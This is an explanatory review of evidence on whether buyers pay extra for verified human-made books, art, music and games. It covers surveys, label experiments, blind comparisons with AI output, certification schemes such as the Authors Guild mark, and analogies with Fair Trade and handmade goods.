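# Will Buyers Pay for Verified Human-Made Creative Work? Evidence from Experiments, Markets and AI Backlashes

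## What counts as human-made and how a premium is measured

A human premium is the extra amount buyers pay for a book, picture, song or game because they believe a human made it, with the work itself held constant. Marketing researchers were already studying something similar for handmade goods before the arrival of generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, music or computer code on request. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that new book releases tripled between 2022 and 2025, and that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI-generated text.

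People disagree about whether buyers will pay extra for human-made work, and why. One view is that human origin itself earns a premium, as it does for handmade furniture. Another is that buyers pay for the work and stop caring who or what made it once the choice costs them money. A third is that audiences pay for a particular person and the implied promise that this person really did the work. Backlashes against suspected AI books, songs and games are the most visible evidence, but they are among the hardest to interpret, because the people complaining may never have been customers, and customers may object more to being deceived than to the use of AI.

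### Degrees of AI use

Many works now involve some AI, in varying amounts. One novelist might use a spelling checker or ask a chatbot what year a railway line opened. Another might have a model propose the plot, then write every sentence alone. A third might have a model draft whole chapters, then spend a month cutting and rewriting them. Someone else might type a single prompt and sell the result unedited.

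In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) split AI use in writing into four factors rather than a single scale from less AI to more: whether the writer could have managed without AI, how much effort the writer put in, how deliberately the writer steered the model, and how much of the output went into the final text unchanged. Each of their 727 participants considered one hypothetical case, as either its reader or its writer, and decided whether the writer needed to disclose the AI use. Participants leaned towards disclosure when the writer could not have done the job alone or had pasted in the output mostly unchanged. Effort made no detectable difference, which is some evidence against the view that audiences pay for hours of labour.

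When the writer had let the AI take the lead, people imagining themselves as the writer had about 80% lower odds of calling disclosure necessary than people imagining themselves as the reader. The gap nearly disappeared when the writer had deliberately steered the model, because steering reassured readers and, if anything, made writers feel they had more to disclose.

Professionals and their customers also differ on which uses of AI they accept. *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* (University of Cambridge, 2025) reports that 97% of 258 novelists surveyed felt "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels, 87% about short sections, 43% about editing and 30% about looking up facts. In a YouGov poll of readers for the book-marketing firm Black Château Enterprises (2025), 28% would never accept AI in making a book, while 40% would accept it for copy-editing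 and 24% for outlining. The firm's announcement gave no sample size, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but no listed use had majority support.

The market research firm Quantic Foundry (2025) found that video game players disliked AI most in art, music and dialogue, while about half were positive or neutral towards AI that adjusts a game's difficulty. Valve, which runs the Steam game store, makes a similar distinction. GamingOnLinux's *Valve tweak Steam AI disclosure form for developers* (2026) reported that developers must declare AI content that players see or hear, but not AI tools that only save developers time.

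Even a single organisation can change its definition of human-made work. The Authors Guild, an American writers' association, originally let authors call a book "Human Authored" if they had used AI for brainstorming and outlining. Authors objected, and in its *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* the Guild removed both words from its definition, because a detailed enough outline could replace the author's own creativity.

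Experiments also have to define "human-made", and their definitions can be broad. In the market set up for *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), people made the "human-designed" computer games by typing three rounds of requests to an AI coding agent, which wrote the code. A book produced that way would not qualify for the Guild's mark. So when one study finds a premium for "human-made" work and another does not, the reason may be that the studies sold different things, not that their buyers differed.

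### Why buyers cannot check

A shopper can judge the size of a print before buying it and decide after a month on the wall whether the colours were a mistake, but can't tell who drew it by looking. Economists call a product like this a credence good because it has a quality that the buyer cannot check even after using it. Conlon and Schwardmann's players could not tell AI-designed games from human-designed ones even after playing them. Without any information about the games' origin, they put the chance of a human designer at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the human ones. Experts are not obviously better at telling the difference. The Authors Guild says in its *Human Authored FAQ* that it knows of no truly reliable test for AI-generated material, which is why it relies on signed promises.

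In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to explain what happens in a market when sellers know something that buyers cannot find out. Buyers who cannot tell a bad car, or "lemon", from a good one offer a price that suits the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them off the market, so the average gets worse and buyers lower their offers again.

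The same reasoning applies to pictures. Suppose buyers would pay $30 for a print they knew a person had drawn, and $14 for an equally attractive one they knew software had generated. If three in four prints on sale come from people, a buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay about $26, which is $14 plus three quarters of the $16 difference. An artist who needs $24 per print can keep selling at that price. If generated prints then become so common that only one in four comes from a person, the same buyer will pay about $18. The artist stops selling, human-made prints become rarer still, and the price falls further towards $14.

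An honest artist can write "drawn by a human" beside her work, but the seller of a generated print can add the same words at no cost and charge $12 more if buyers believe them. Buyers who realize this will stop believing the claim from anyone, including honest artists, unless something makes it expensive to lie.

Akerlof's argument has two weaknesses. It requires buyers who care about origin, because sellers gain nothing by lying about a quality that buyers won't pay for. It also requires makers to leave when the price falls, and creative people often don't. The University of Cambridge cites median earnings of £7,000 for UK authors in 2022, so money can hardly be their only reason for writing. Reimers and Waldfogel found that average book quality, measured by usage, declined as AI books multiplied, but that AI had not displaced authors who were active before language models.

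### Two labels and two quantities

Sellers or stores can give buyers the missing information by marking either work made with AI or work made by humans. An AI disclosure label, like the one on Steam, is a notice that AI was used to make a work. A human-made certificate is a mark a seller uses to claim that a human made the work, backed by a promise, an audit or evidence of the process.

Disclosure and certification give sellers different reasons to be dishonest. Sellers who would lose by disclosing AI use may stay silent, so an unlabelled work could be human-made or AI-made. With certification, the risk is that sellers will falsely claim their work is human-made to gain from the certificate. A work without a certificate may be AI-made, or its human creator may never have applied for one. The Guild wants AI books to be labelled and is campaigning for a law to require it, while offering its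 own mark in the meantime.

The human premium is the extra amount a buyer will pay on learning that a human made the work. The AI penalty is how much ratings or payments fall when a work is labelled AI-made, compared with the same work unlabelled. People often confuse the two, and the print example shows why they shouldn't. Suppose buyers trust both labels and, as before, their price for an unlabelled print depends on how likely they think it is that a person drew it.

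| The same print | If buyers think 3 in 4 unlabelled prints are human-made | If buyers think 1 in 4 are |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled human-made | $30 | $30 |
| No label | $26 | $18 |
| Labelled AI-made | $14 | $14 |
| Human premium | $4 | $12 |
| AI penalty | $12 | $4 |

Buyers' tastes are the same in both columns, with a $16 price gap between prints labelled human-made and prints labelled AI-made. The columns differ only in how strongly buyers suspect that an unlabelled print is AI-made. In the trusting market, a certificate adds little to the price, while a disclosure label nearly halves it. In the suspicious market, a certificate is valuable and disclosure lowers the price only slightly, because buyers already suspected that unlabelled prints were AI-made. If AI work becomes a larger share of what is on sale and buyers notice, the disclosure penalty should shrink and the certification premium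 should grow, even if buyers don't come to like human art more.

Real labels probably do more than shift beliefs. Many people buy a print without wondering who made it, and a label of either kind prompts them to ask. Still, the two quantities do seem to differ in real studies as well as in invented examples. According to MIT Sloan, Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline's 2023 paper, *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion*, found that people who knew where a piece of content came from were biased towards the human work but showed no aversion to the AI's. The study tested persuasive writing rather than art, and the AI models of 2023 are long out of date, so the pattern is more useful than the size of the effect.

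### Finding out what someone would really pay

In the YouGov poll, 61% of respondents said they would feel less fulfilled if they learned that a book they had read was written by AI. This is a stated preference, meaning what people say they would choose, feel or pay. A revealed preference is what they choose or pay when they have to give something up. Ratings measure something else, because someone can think less of a story and still want to know how it ends. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, reported in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, readers rated a story lower when it had an AI label, but their willingness to pay to finish it did not differ.

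Asking people directly for their willingness to pay, the highest price at which they would still buy, tends to produce unreliable answers. People can overstate their figure for human art to look good when they don't have to buy anything, and buyers in a real sale can understate theirs in the hope of a lower price. In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure that deals with both problems.

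Take a buyer, Ana, to whom a print is worth exactly $20.

1. Ana writes down the highest price she would pay.
2. A random device picks a price between $0 and $30, every amount being equally likely.
3. If that price is at or below her figure, she buys the print at the random price. If it is above her figure, she keeps her money and goes home without the print.

Suppose a buyer values a print at $20 and writes down that amount. If the price drawn is $12, she buys the print for $12 and gains $8. If the price drawn is $25, she doesn't get the print and pays nothing.

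If she exaggerates and writes $26, the outcome changes only for draws between $20 and $26, when she overpays. At a draw of $24, for example, she must pay $24 for a print worth $20 to her. Writing $14 instead wouldn't lower the price of anything she buys, and at a draw of $17 she would miss a print that would have left her $3 better off.

For any stated figure *b*, her average gain in dollars is (20*b* − *b*²/2) / 30, which is largest when *b* is 20. Stating her true value of $20 therefore gains her $6.67 on average, while stating $26 or $14 gains her $6.07. Her figure determines whether she buys but doesn't affect the price. Ordinary shopping doesn't work this way, so researchers have to explain the rule explicitly. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots that used the provider's cost in place of a random price, warned participants that no bid could change that cost and tested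 their understanding before they began.

This procedure depends on the sale actually happening. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) followed the same steps for access to AI models, with bids from $0 to $15, but never carried out the transactions, and so describes the bids as "hypothetical or weakly incentivized". Conlon and Schwardmann carried out the sales, using a spinner to set a price between $0 and $1. Buyers paid from their bonuses and then had to play the game they ended up with for at least a minute.

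Small stakes still leave a weakness. If every price on a one-dollar spinner is equally likely, a participant who misstates their value by ten cents loses only half a cent on average. Someone who wants to feel loyal to human designers can therefore add ten cents to the value they state for each human-designed game, which would make the human premium look bigger than it is.

Measuring a premium requires honest prices, but the work must also stay constant while the label changes. Showing everyone the same picture and telling half of them that a machine made it would meet the second condition, but it would involve deceiving participants, which experimental economists mostly refuse to do. Conlon and Schwardmann avoided deception by revealing the origin of the games to a random subset of buyers and withholding it from the rest. Any difference in quality between human and AI games was present in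 both groups, so it cancelled out when they were compared.

*Valuing AI Art* (2026) is a plan for real-money auctions of prints and of mugs with haiku on them. The plan is to keep only items whose origin people could not guess, and to match each human item with an AI one for which people would hypothetically pay about the same. Four bidders then compete, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Because the winner's own bid doesn't set the price, bidders do best to bid what the item is worth to them, as they do with a random price. Every bidder is told either that the items are human-made or that they are AI-generated. Without bids on unlabelled items for comparison, a gap between the two sets of bids could reflect a premium for human work, a penalty for AI work or both.

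## The case that buyers will pay more for human work

Writers' associations, sellers of certificates and some consumer researchers expect people to pay for human origin itself. When the Authors Guild launched its "Human Authored" mark, its chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, spoke of "the reader's desire for human connection", and the Guild argued that readers have a right to know whether a person or a machine wrote a book. In Marketplace's *Authors Guild to offer “Human Authored” label on books*, Douglas Preston, a novelist on the Guild's council, called the mark "a declaration of how important storytelling is to who we are". The Guild hopes the mark will work like an organic or fair-trade sticker on groceries.

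That hope is more about sales than prices. If two thrillers both cost $9.99 and a reader picks the one with the mark, its author gains a sale but no premium. Rasenberger expected the mark to matter most on sites like Amazon's Kindle store, where AI-generated books are common, and to help little-known writers more than well-known ones with loyal readers.

*Dream machine* (2026), a book about AI and the creative economy, claims that work earns an "Authenticity Premium" when audiences can verify its human authorship. It defines this premium as "the measurable excess of attention, willingness to pay, and cultural credit" that audiences give such work. Part of its evidence is that musicians with tours, named producers, record labels and press coverage get more playlist placements and listening than the mass of synthetic uploads. But those musicians also have marketing budgets and existing fans,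 and their songs may be better. A human guitarist with no label, tour or press would probably do badly too. The comparison doesn't hold the work constant, so it can't show a human premium in the sense used here.

Ellis Jones, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross who studies ethical labels, told Marketplace that he could see a segment of affluent consumers paying more for human-made work, while most shoppers "just sort of accept whatever". He expects an artisanal market, like the one for hand-thrown pottery, alongside a much larger market in which few people ask whether a human made the work.

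### Why human work might be worth more

One reason buyers may pay more for human work is the effort that goes into it. Sheena Iyengar, a marketing professor at Columbia Business School, argues that the labour, creativity and passion behind human art give each work a value that a machine can't achieve. In 2004, the psychologist Justin Kruger and colleagues proposed a related idea, the effort heuristic. Quality is hard to judge, so people use the work that went into something as a shortcut. The researchers showed people two paintings by the same artist, telling half of them that the first had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and the other half the opposite. People preferred the first painting when they thought it had taken longer, and tended to prefer the second when they thought that one had. In another experiment, people judged a poem to be worth more money when they believed the poet had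 spent longer on it.

Ziano and colleagues tried to repeat both experiments in 2023, according to FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a database of replications. The painting result held, but the poem result failed the first time and was mixed in a second, revised attempt. Effort can also count against a work. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues asked undergraduates to rate the creativity of twenty everyday drawings, as opposed to professional art, and reported an "effort-derogation effect". Perhaps people take long hours as a sign of care in a professional but of difficulty in an amateur. If so, effort would least help the unknown human makers who most need a reason for buyers to choose them.

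Another reason is that an original connects its owner to its maker. *Humans versus AI* (Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2012 study by George Newman and Paul Bloom, whose participants preferred artworks labelled as originals to identical ones labelled as forgeries. Only the supposed history of the works differed, so it must have mattered. It is less clear how far this applies to AI. A forgery involves a lie, which people may dislike whoever tells it. An original painting is also a single object that the artist touched, whereas buyers of novels, songs and games get copies, so any link to the maker has to come from authorship alone.

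Supporters also argue from scarcity. AI can add pictures and books without limit while human output can't grow much, so they expect human work to become rare by comparison. But the premium depends on how many human-made works are for sale relative to the number of buyers who value them highly. Suppose 1,000 people each want one print, and 100 of them would pay $40 extra for a human-made one while the other 900 would pay $2 extra. If artists have 1,000 prints to sell at a single price, they can charge a premium of only $2, because they need all 1,000 buyers. If they have 100 prints, they can charge $40.

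But adding a million AI-generated prints to this market doesn't change the number of human prints, so the premium stays the same. The premium rises only if human artists make less, and in the example it reaches $40 after nine in ten human prints have gone. A large supply of AI work can also make a certificate more valuable by making buyers suspicious, but that effect doesn't come from scarcity. So far human makers haven't left in large numbers. Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI had not displaced established authors, and the stock of older human books and recordings doesn't shrink.

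Finally, some buyers want to support the people who make creative work. Marketplace mentions two ethical worries that certifiers hope to appeal to: that AI companies used artists' work without consent, and that AI threatens creative jobs. These buyers are partly making a donation, so they should care how much of the price reaches the artist, which a certificate of human authorship doesn't show. As with other donations, they are also tempted to leave it to others, since one reader's extra two dollars won't decide whether novelists survive as a profession.

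### What people say they would pay

The most direct survey question on the subject comes from a study in Bangladesh. *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 70 people, most of them students, and 72.9% (51 people) said they would pay more for human-made work. The sample wasn't random, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. About half of the respondents said they rarely or never bought creative work.

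The wording of the questions matters more than the sample size. Sultana and colleagues first asked people which they would prefer, a human work that showed the effort behind it or a comparable AI work that gave no sign of how it was made. They then asked, as a yes-or-no question, whether people would pay more for the human work. A yes could therefore reflect either the human maker or the visible effort. Respondents also didn't have to buy anything or name an amount, so someone willing to pay five cents more would give the same answer as someone willing to pay double.

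The survey is more useful on what makes effort visible. Respondents most often chose videos of the work in progress (23.1% of selections), followed by time spent (15.6%) and written explanations (15.0%). They chose mistakes and imperfections less often. Artists who want to show that a person made something would therefore do better to film themselves working than to leave in imperfections, which software could imitate.

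The largest survey on music, which the polling firm Ipsos ran for the streaming service Deezer, covered 9,000 people in eight countries and was published in November 2025. Eighty per cent wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music, 45% of streaming users wanted to be able to filter it out, and 40% said they would skip it. Deezer labels AI music on its own service, so it had an interest in the results. Subscribers also pay the same monthly fee whether or not they skip a song. The answers therefore show what people would rather hear, which might influence which service they choose, but not how much they would pay for human music.

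Surveys of readers point the same way. In the YouGov poll for Black Château Enterprises, 28% said they would never accept AI in making a book. They were saying what they find acceptable, so it isn't clear how much extra, if anything, they would pay to avoid AI. They might pay more for a guarantee, or they might just expect every honestly sold book to be free of AI at the normal price.

### What labels do to ratings and imagined prices

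Most experimenters show people a work, vary whether they say a human or an AI made it, and compare the ratings, rather than asking about human and AI art in general. Two sets of experiments published in 2023 shaped much of the later discussion. Both used images that predate today's generators, so they are now useful mainly for how they separated the effect of the label from that of the picture.

In research summarised by Columbia Business School, Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar began with 14 obscure pictures by famous artists, Warhol and Gauguin among them, and 14 that AI had generated in matching styles. In a pretest, people generally couldn't tell them apart. In the first experiment, 119 people rated 14 images labelled as human-made and 14 labelled as AI-made, with the labels assigned at random. On a seven-point scale, the AI label lowered ratings by 0.18 points on average,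 but it lowered ratings of how expensive the work seemed by 0.45 points. In the last of the six experiments, which used a representative US sample of 527 people in 2023, people who saw a painting with an AI label put its value 62% lower than those who saw it with a human label.

The researchers also found that people rated the same human-labelled painting as more creative if they had just seen one labelled as AI-made than if they had just seen another labelled as human-made. Horton therefore suggests that artists at fairs remind visitors that much of the art they buy on Etsy, an online marketplace, comes from an algorithm, while the art in front of them is made by hand. But no one in the experiments bought a painting, so higher creativity ratings may not lead to sales.

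Bellaiche and colleagues took 30 pictures, all made by AI, and randomly labeled each one as human or AI work. Among 149 participants, the human label slightly raised how much people liked a picture (by 0.17 standard deviations) and how beautiful they found it (0.22). It had larger effects on how profound they found it (0.47) and how much money they thought it was worth (0.61).

The question's wording again weakens this result as evidence for a premium. Participants answered "How much money would this work be worth?" on a scale from 1 to 5, which asks about the market. A person can correctly think that human art sells for more without being willing to pay more for it themselves. The follow-up study, with 148 participants, also gives little support to the idea that effort explains the gap in monetary worth. How much effort people thought had gone into a picture changed the label's effect on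 liking and beauty, but not on worth.

Later work suggests that the bias is real but small to moderate, and that it varies with the setting and the audience. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) pooled the results of earlier experiments and found that knowing AI was involved had a small negative effect on perceptions of features such as colour and on feelings and liking, and a moderate one on judgements of meaning and skill. *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the bias was stronger in online experiments than in laboratories or galleries, and stronger among older people. Many of the experiments described the AI as an artist working alone. De Rooij told Dolan that this could provoke fears of machines replacing people, and that it doesn't match how artists normally use AI.

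*Where does the bias begin?* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which all the art was AI-generated and only the labels varied. The bias against art labelled as AI-made was much smaller when conditions favoured quick, automatic reactions than when people had to deliberate, and it shrank when a short description helped viewers interpret the picture. If buyers value human work because it seems to mean something, sellers of AI art may be able to supply some of that meaning with a written description, which is much cheaper than hiring a painter.

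For writing, the evidence is more uniform. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with about 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. Disclosing AI authorship lowered evaluations by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, describes how the researchers tried to remove the effect by swapping human characters for aliens, giving the AI a name and a gender, and presenting the story as a collaboration between a person and a machine. None of these changes reliably removed it. In several of the experiments, readers knew only that the supposed human author was "a participant in a prior study", so they were reacting to human origin itself.

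Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, tested 556 readers on passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Some readers saw no labels, others saw correct labels, and the rest saw the labels swapped. Readers favoured passages labelled as human, whoever had written them. AI models judging the same texts showed a stronger bias in the same direction. He suggests that the models absorbed it from human culture during training. The models have no financial or personal stake in supporting human writers, so their bias suggests that a lower rating for AI-labelled work can reflect a learned convention about what to say.

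### Is human work raised or AI work lowered?

Most of these experiments have no unlabelled group, so they can't separate a human premium from an AI penalty. Sultana and colleagues cite Bellaiche's study as evidence that people rate human art higher rather than AI art lower, but Bellaiche's participants never rated an unlabelled picture. De Rooij's pooled figures have a similar limit because they mix comparisons against human-labelled art with comparisons against unlabelled art.

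Experiments with an unlabelled group have produced conflicting results. In Horton's second experiment, 415 people saw the 28 images with an AI label on all of them, with no label, or with a notice that some were AI-made. People rated the AI-labelled images as less skilful and less expensive than the unlabelled ones, which is an AI penalty. Rotterdam School of Management (2024) describes a master's thesis by Merel Meijer with the same result. She showed 248 people one AI-generated artwork in an online gallery and told only half of them that AI had made it. Those who were told said they would pay less. Even so, about half of them said they would pay over €200, which suggests that people overstate what they would pay when they aren't spending real money.

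*Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) reports an experiment in which listeners heard the same songs presented as AI-generated music, as soundtracks (which implied a human composer) or with no label. Average liking was 3.18 for the soundtracks, 2.88 for the AI-labelled songs and 2.87 for the unlabelled ones. Implying a human composer thus raised ratings, while the AI label did not lower them. However, "soundtrack" also suggests a film, and people may have listened more generously because they were imagining a scene.

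Both patterns fit the print example in the previous section, where the result depends on what people assume when there is no label. Horton ran his second experiment no later than 2018, and his pretest suggested that people took most unlabelled images to be human-made. An AI label therefore gave them new information, while a human label would have added little. By 2025, listeners may already have suspected that unlabelled songs were AI-made. But pictures and songs differ in many other ways, and Meijer found a penalty as late as 2024, so this explanation is a guess. Researchers could test it by repeating a single experiment every year.

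The strength of the preference for human work also depends on whether people see it beside AI work. In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025), 102 people who had to choose between two works tended to prefer human art, but the preference didn't show up reliably when 250 people rated works one at a time. But the preference can appear without side-by-side viewing. In *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence*, separate groups saw art under only one label, and the average impression was 5.12 with the human label and 4.47 with the AI label. A preference that strengthens in direct comparison should help certifiers, because shops display many works at once. For that to happen, shoppers would have to notice the mark and suspect that works without it were made by AI.

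It is harder to say whether these attitudes are hardening or softening. De Rooij thinks resistance "may be transitional rather than permanent", as it was with photography, and points to the weaker bias among younger people. That age difference could mean each generation minds less than the last, or that people mind more as they get older. Raj's team saw no sign of the penalty wearing off while they collected data, but they stopped in June 2024, and De Rooij's pooled experiments go up to September of that year. Since then the models have improved a lot, and many more people have used them.

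The payments in these label experiments were all hypothetical. Players in Conlon and Schwardmann's study spent their own bonuses and showed no preference for human-designed games.

### The comparison with organic, Fair Trade and handmade goods

Supporters answer the complaint about imaginary money by saying that shoppers already pay real money for qualities they can't taste or see. Jones told Marketplace that "decades of data" showed that people pay "enormous premiums" for products they can be certain are more ethical.

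In *Consumer Demand for the Fair Trade Label* (2015), Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira tested whether an ethical label would raise coffee sales. They used the two best-selling bulk coffees in 26 stores of an American grocery chain, both already Fair Trade certified. Some stores put the Fair Trade label on the bins while others used a similar-looking generic label, and then the stores swapped. The generic label helped separate the effect of the ethical claim from that of an eye-catching sticker. Sales rose by almost 10% with the Fair Trade label.

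The researchers then raised the prices of the labelled coffees. Sales of the more expensive one held steady after an 8% increase, so revenue from it rose by about 8%. Sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% after a 9% increase, which cut revenue from it by nearly a quarter. Shoppers who already bought the more expensive coffee were willing to pay extra for ethics, while many who bought the cheaper one liked the label but switched when it raised the price. These results support Jones's forecast of an affluent segment more than his forecast of "enormous premiums".

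Fair Trade is comparable to human-made work in some ways. Both are credence qualities, meaning that buyers can't verify them by consuming the product and must rely on a third party. A label can also influence purchases by people who would never have asked about the product's origin. Jones added that "the more certain, the higher the premium", which puts human-made certificates at a disadvantage because the Authors Guild relies on signed promises, while a Fair Trade certifier can inspect a farm.

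The difference in costs is a bigger problem. Growing coffee under Fair Trade rules costs somewhat more, and an 8% premium can cover much of the gap, but writing a novel by hand costs vastly more than generating one. On a $10 book, an 8% premium is 80 cents. An author who sells 100,000 copies would get an extra $80,000, but one who sells 500 would get $400, which won't pay for months of work. A premium that size would therefore do least for the little-known writers whom Rasenberger most wants to help. They need readers to refuse the cheaper book or be willing to pay several times as much for theirs.

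Organic food is a weaker comparison. Many people buy it because they believe it is healthier for them and their children, which gives them a reason to pay more even if they don't care about farming. A human-made novel has no equivalent benefit unless readers get something from knowing that a person wrote it. They may well do so, but supporters still need to prove this, and organic food sales aren't evidence for it.

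Handmade goods are the closest comparison to human-made creative work, because buyers of both pay for a person's involvement when a machine could do the job. Christoph Fuchs, Martin Schreier and Stijn van Osselaer found in *The Handmade Effect* (2015) that people were more attracted to products described as handmade, largely because they felt that such products "contain love". People were more inclined to buy handmade than machine-made gifts for someone they loved, but not for a more distant acquaintance. If creative work follows the same pattern, buyers would pay a much larger premium for a human-drawn portrait of a friend or a human-written wedding song than for human-made background music in a café or a human-written thriller to read on a plane.

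## The case that buyers pay for the work, whoever made it

Someone who buys a thriller for a flight gets the same plot, jokes and sentences whoever wrote them. People who think buyers pay for the work also argue that most buyers can't tell who or what made it, that AI work costs very little to produce, and that audiences who don't know its origin often like it at least as much as human work. They discount surveys in which people promise to pay extra for human work, because respondents can disapprove of AI without giving anything up.

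The strongest version of this view is that the maker has no effect on what people pay once real money is involved. A weaker version is that buyers value human origin, but by less than the difference in price. Suppose a reader would pay up to $14 for a human-written thriller and up to $9 for an equally good AI-written one. If the human book costs $10 and the AI book $2, the human book is worth $4 more to her than its price, and the AI book $7 more. She buys the AI book, even though she could truthfully tell a pollster that she prefers human writers.

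Price should count for less with novels than with stock pictures or background music, which people use in bulk and barely look at or listen to. If the thriller takes eight hours to read, the $8 saving comes to a dollar an hour, and many readers would give that up for a book they expected to enjoy slightly more.

### Who makes this case

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, argue that readers may choose books they know are AI-made if the books are cheap enough. They report a median cost of $81 to train a model on one author's works and generate 100,000 words, while the writers in their study would charge $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 covers only raw text, which someone would still have to turn into a coherent novel.

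Their argument has a legal purpose. Jane Ginsburg teaches at Columbia Law School, and the paper argues that training a model to imitate particular authors should not count as fair use, the exception in American copyright law that permits some copying. That argument is stronger if AI-written books take sales from human-written ones. Authors who sue AI companies therefore have a reason to argue in court that readers will accept AI-written substitutes, while their associations tell the public that readers want human work. In authors' lawsuit against Meta, Judge Chhabria ruled for the company but accepted that an AI-written romance can replace a human-written one. He expected established authors with loyal readers to lose little.

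AI companies have a commercial interest in the same conclusion. Sudowrite and the genre-fiction publisher Inkitt help people write whole books with AI, and Suno and Udio generate songs from written requests. All four need audiences who don't mind AI's involvement. After a publisher dropped a horror novel over suspected AI use, a columnist in The Spectator Australia asked whether a machine's authorship matters if readers are entertained. The novel had 3.5 stars on the review site Goodreads.

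### Poems and prose

The best-known blind comparison of human and AI work is already out of date because it used poems by ChatGPT 3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022. In the first of two experiments that Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published in 2024, readers correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or AI 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In the second, 230 people rated five AI poems and five by human poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare and T. S. Eliot, without knowing who had written them. A reanalysis in *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that the AI poems averaged 5.30 on a seven-point scale and the human poems 4.18.

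Porter and Machery suggested that the AI poems were simpler, and that non-experts mistook the difficulty of the human poems for machine incoherence. Chaucer, for example, is hard for a casual reader to understand. The result may therefore reflect a preference for plain verse more than for AI.

In a harder test, Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. Three AI models from 2024 received the same instructions and sample passages. The writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts. The writers strongly preferred the human excerpts, but the general readers leaned towards the AI's.

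The researchers next fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, by training it further on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time. The writers then chose the AI excerpt as better written 58% of the time, and the general readers 70% of the time. The paper mostly reports odds ratios, which make the gap look wider. The odds ratio for general readers is 5.42, but a 70% share means they picked the AI excerpt a little more than twice as often as the human one.

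*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examines the reasons people gave for their preferences. General readers praised excerpts that flowed well and were easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them. The writers paid more attention to the narrator's perspective and to whether an image served a purpose. General readers barely agreed with one another about which excerpt was better, which fits the view that much of the public would accept either version.

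Judges compared machine imitations with imitations that human writers produced to order for $75 an excerpt, so these results don't show that readers prefer a machine's imitation of Marilynne Robinson to her own writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon left the original passages out of the quality comparison because judges might have recognised them or found them online.

A quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart Thompson in *The New York Times* in March 2026 did use famous originals. More than 86,000 readers took part, and Chakrabarty and colleagues report that 54% preferred the AI text. The pair-by-pair results in *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* are less one-sided. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, clearly beat only the science writer Carl Sagan, with 65%, and lost to the novelist Hilary Mantel, with 44%. The other three pairs were within two points of even. On those figures, the human writers would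 have come out slightly ahead without the Sagan passage. Claude also saw each human excerpt and was asked to "craft its own version", so it didn't have to find a subject.

A paragraph leaves out much of what a novelist does, as FlowingData (2026) pointed out about the quiz. *StoryScope* (2026) compared the narrative choices in whole stories and found that AI stories explained their themes more explicitly, followed a single plot line and left fewer loose ends. Human stories had more time jumps and more varied plots. Buyers wouldn't necessarily like the AI stories less, since plenty of successful genre fiction is tidy and explicit. But a reader will notice by the fifth book if the stories are too alike, and a test with one short passage can't detect that.

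### Pictures and songs

How well people recognise AI pictures depends heavily on who chose the pictures. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) picked 120 difficult images, half of them real photographs and half generated by Midjourney. His 165 participants were right 54% of the time. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people judged real photographs and portraits from two generators available in July 2025, and were right 85.2% of the time.

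So it is too strong to say that people can't tell. Still, sellers pick their best output, so the difficult tests are closer to what buyers face in a shop. Some people are much better at spotting AI work than others. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites research in which people who used AI for writing every day identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy. If that skill spreads as more people use the models, the argument that buyers can't tell the difference will weaken, unless the models improve faster.

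The blogger Scott Alexander ran the largest test for art in late 2024. He posted 50 pictures, 24 by human artists and 26 by AI, and 11,123 people judged which were which. The median score was 60%. He also asked people to pick a favourite. AI pictures made up 52% of the set and received 55.6% of the choices, and six of the ten most popular favourites were AI-made. Alexander had removed AI pictures with obvious defects, and his readers chose to take part, so the result applies to selected AI art and an interested audience.

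The evidence on liking is similar in music. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025) found that listeners rated songs from Suno well above human-made songs from Jamendo, a site for independent artists. The Jamendo songs are not hits, but they are a fair stand-in for the work of the little-known musicians whom AI songs are most likely to displace.

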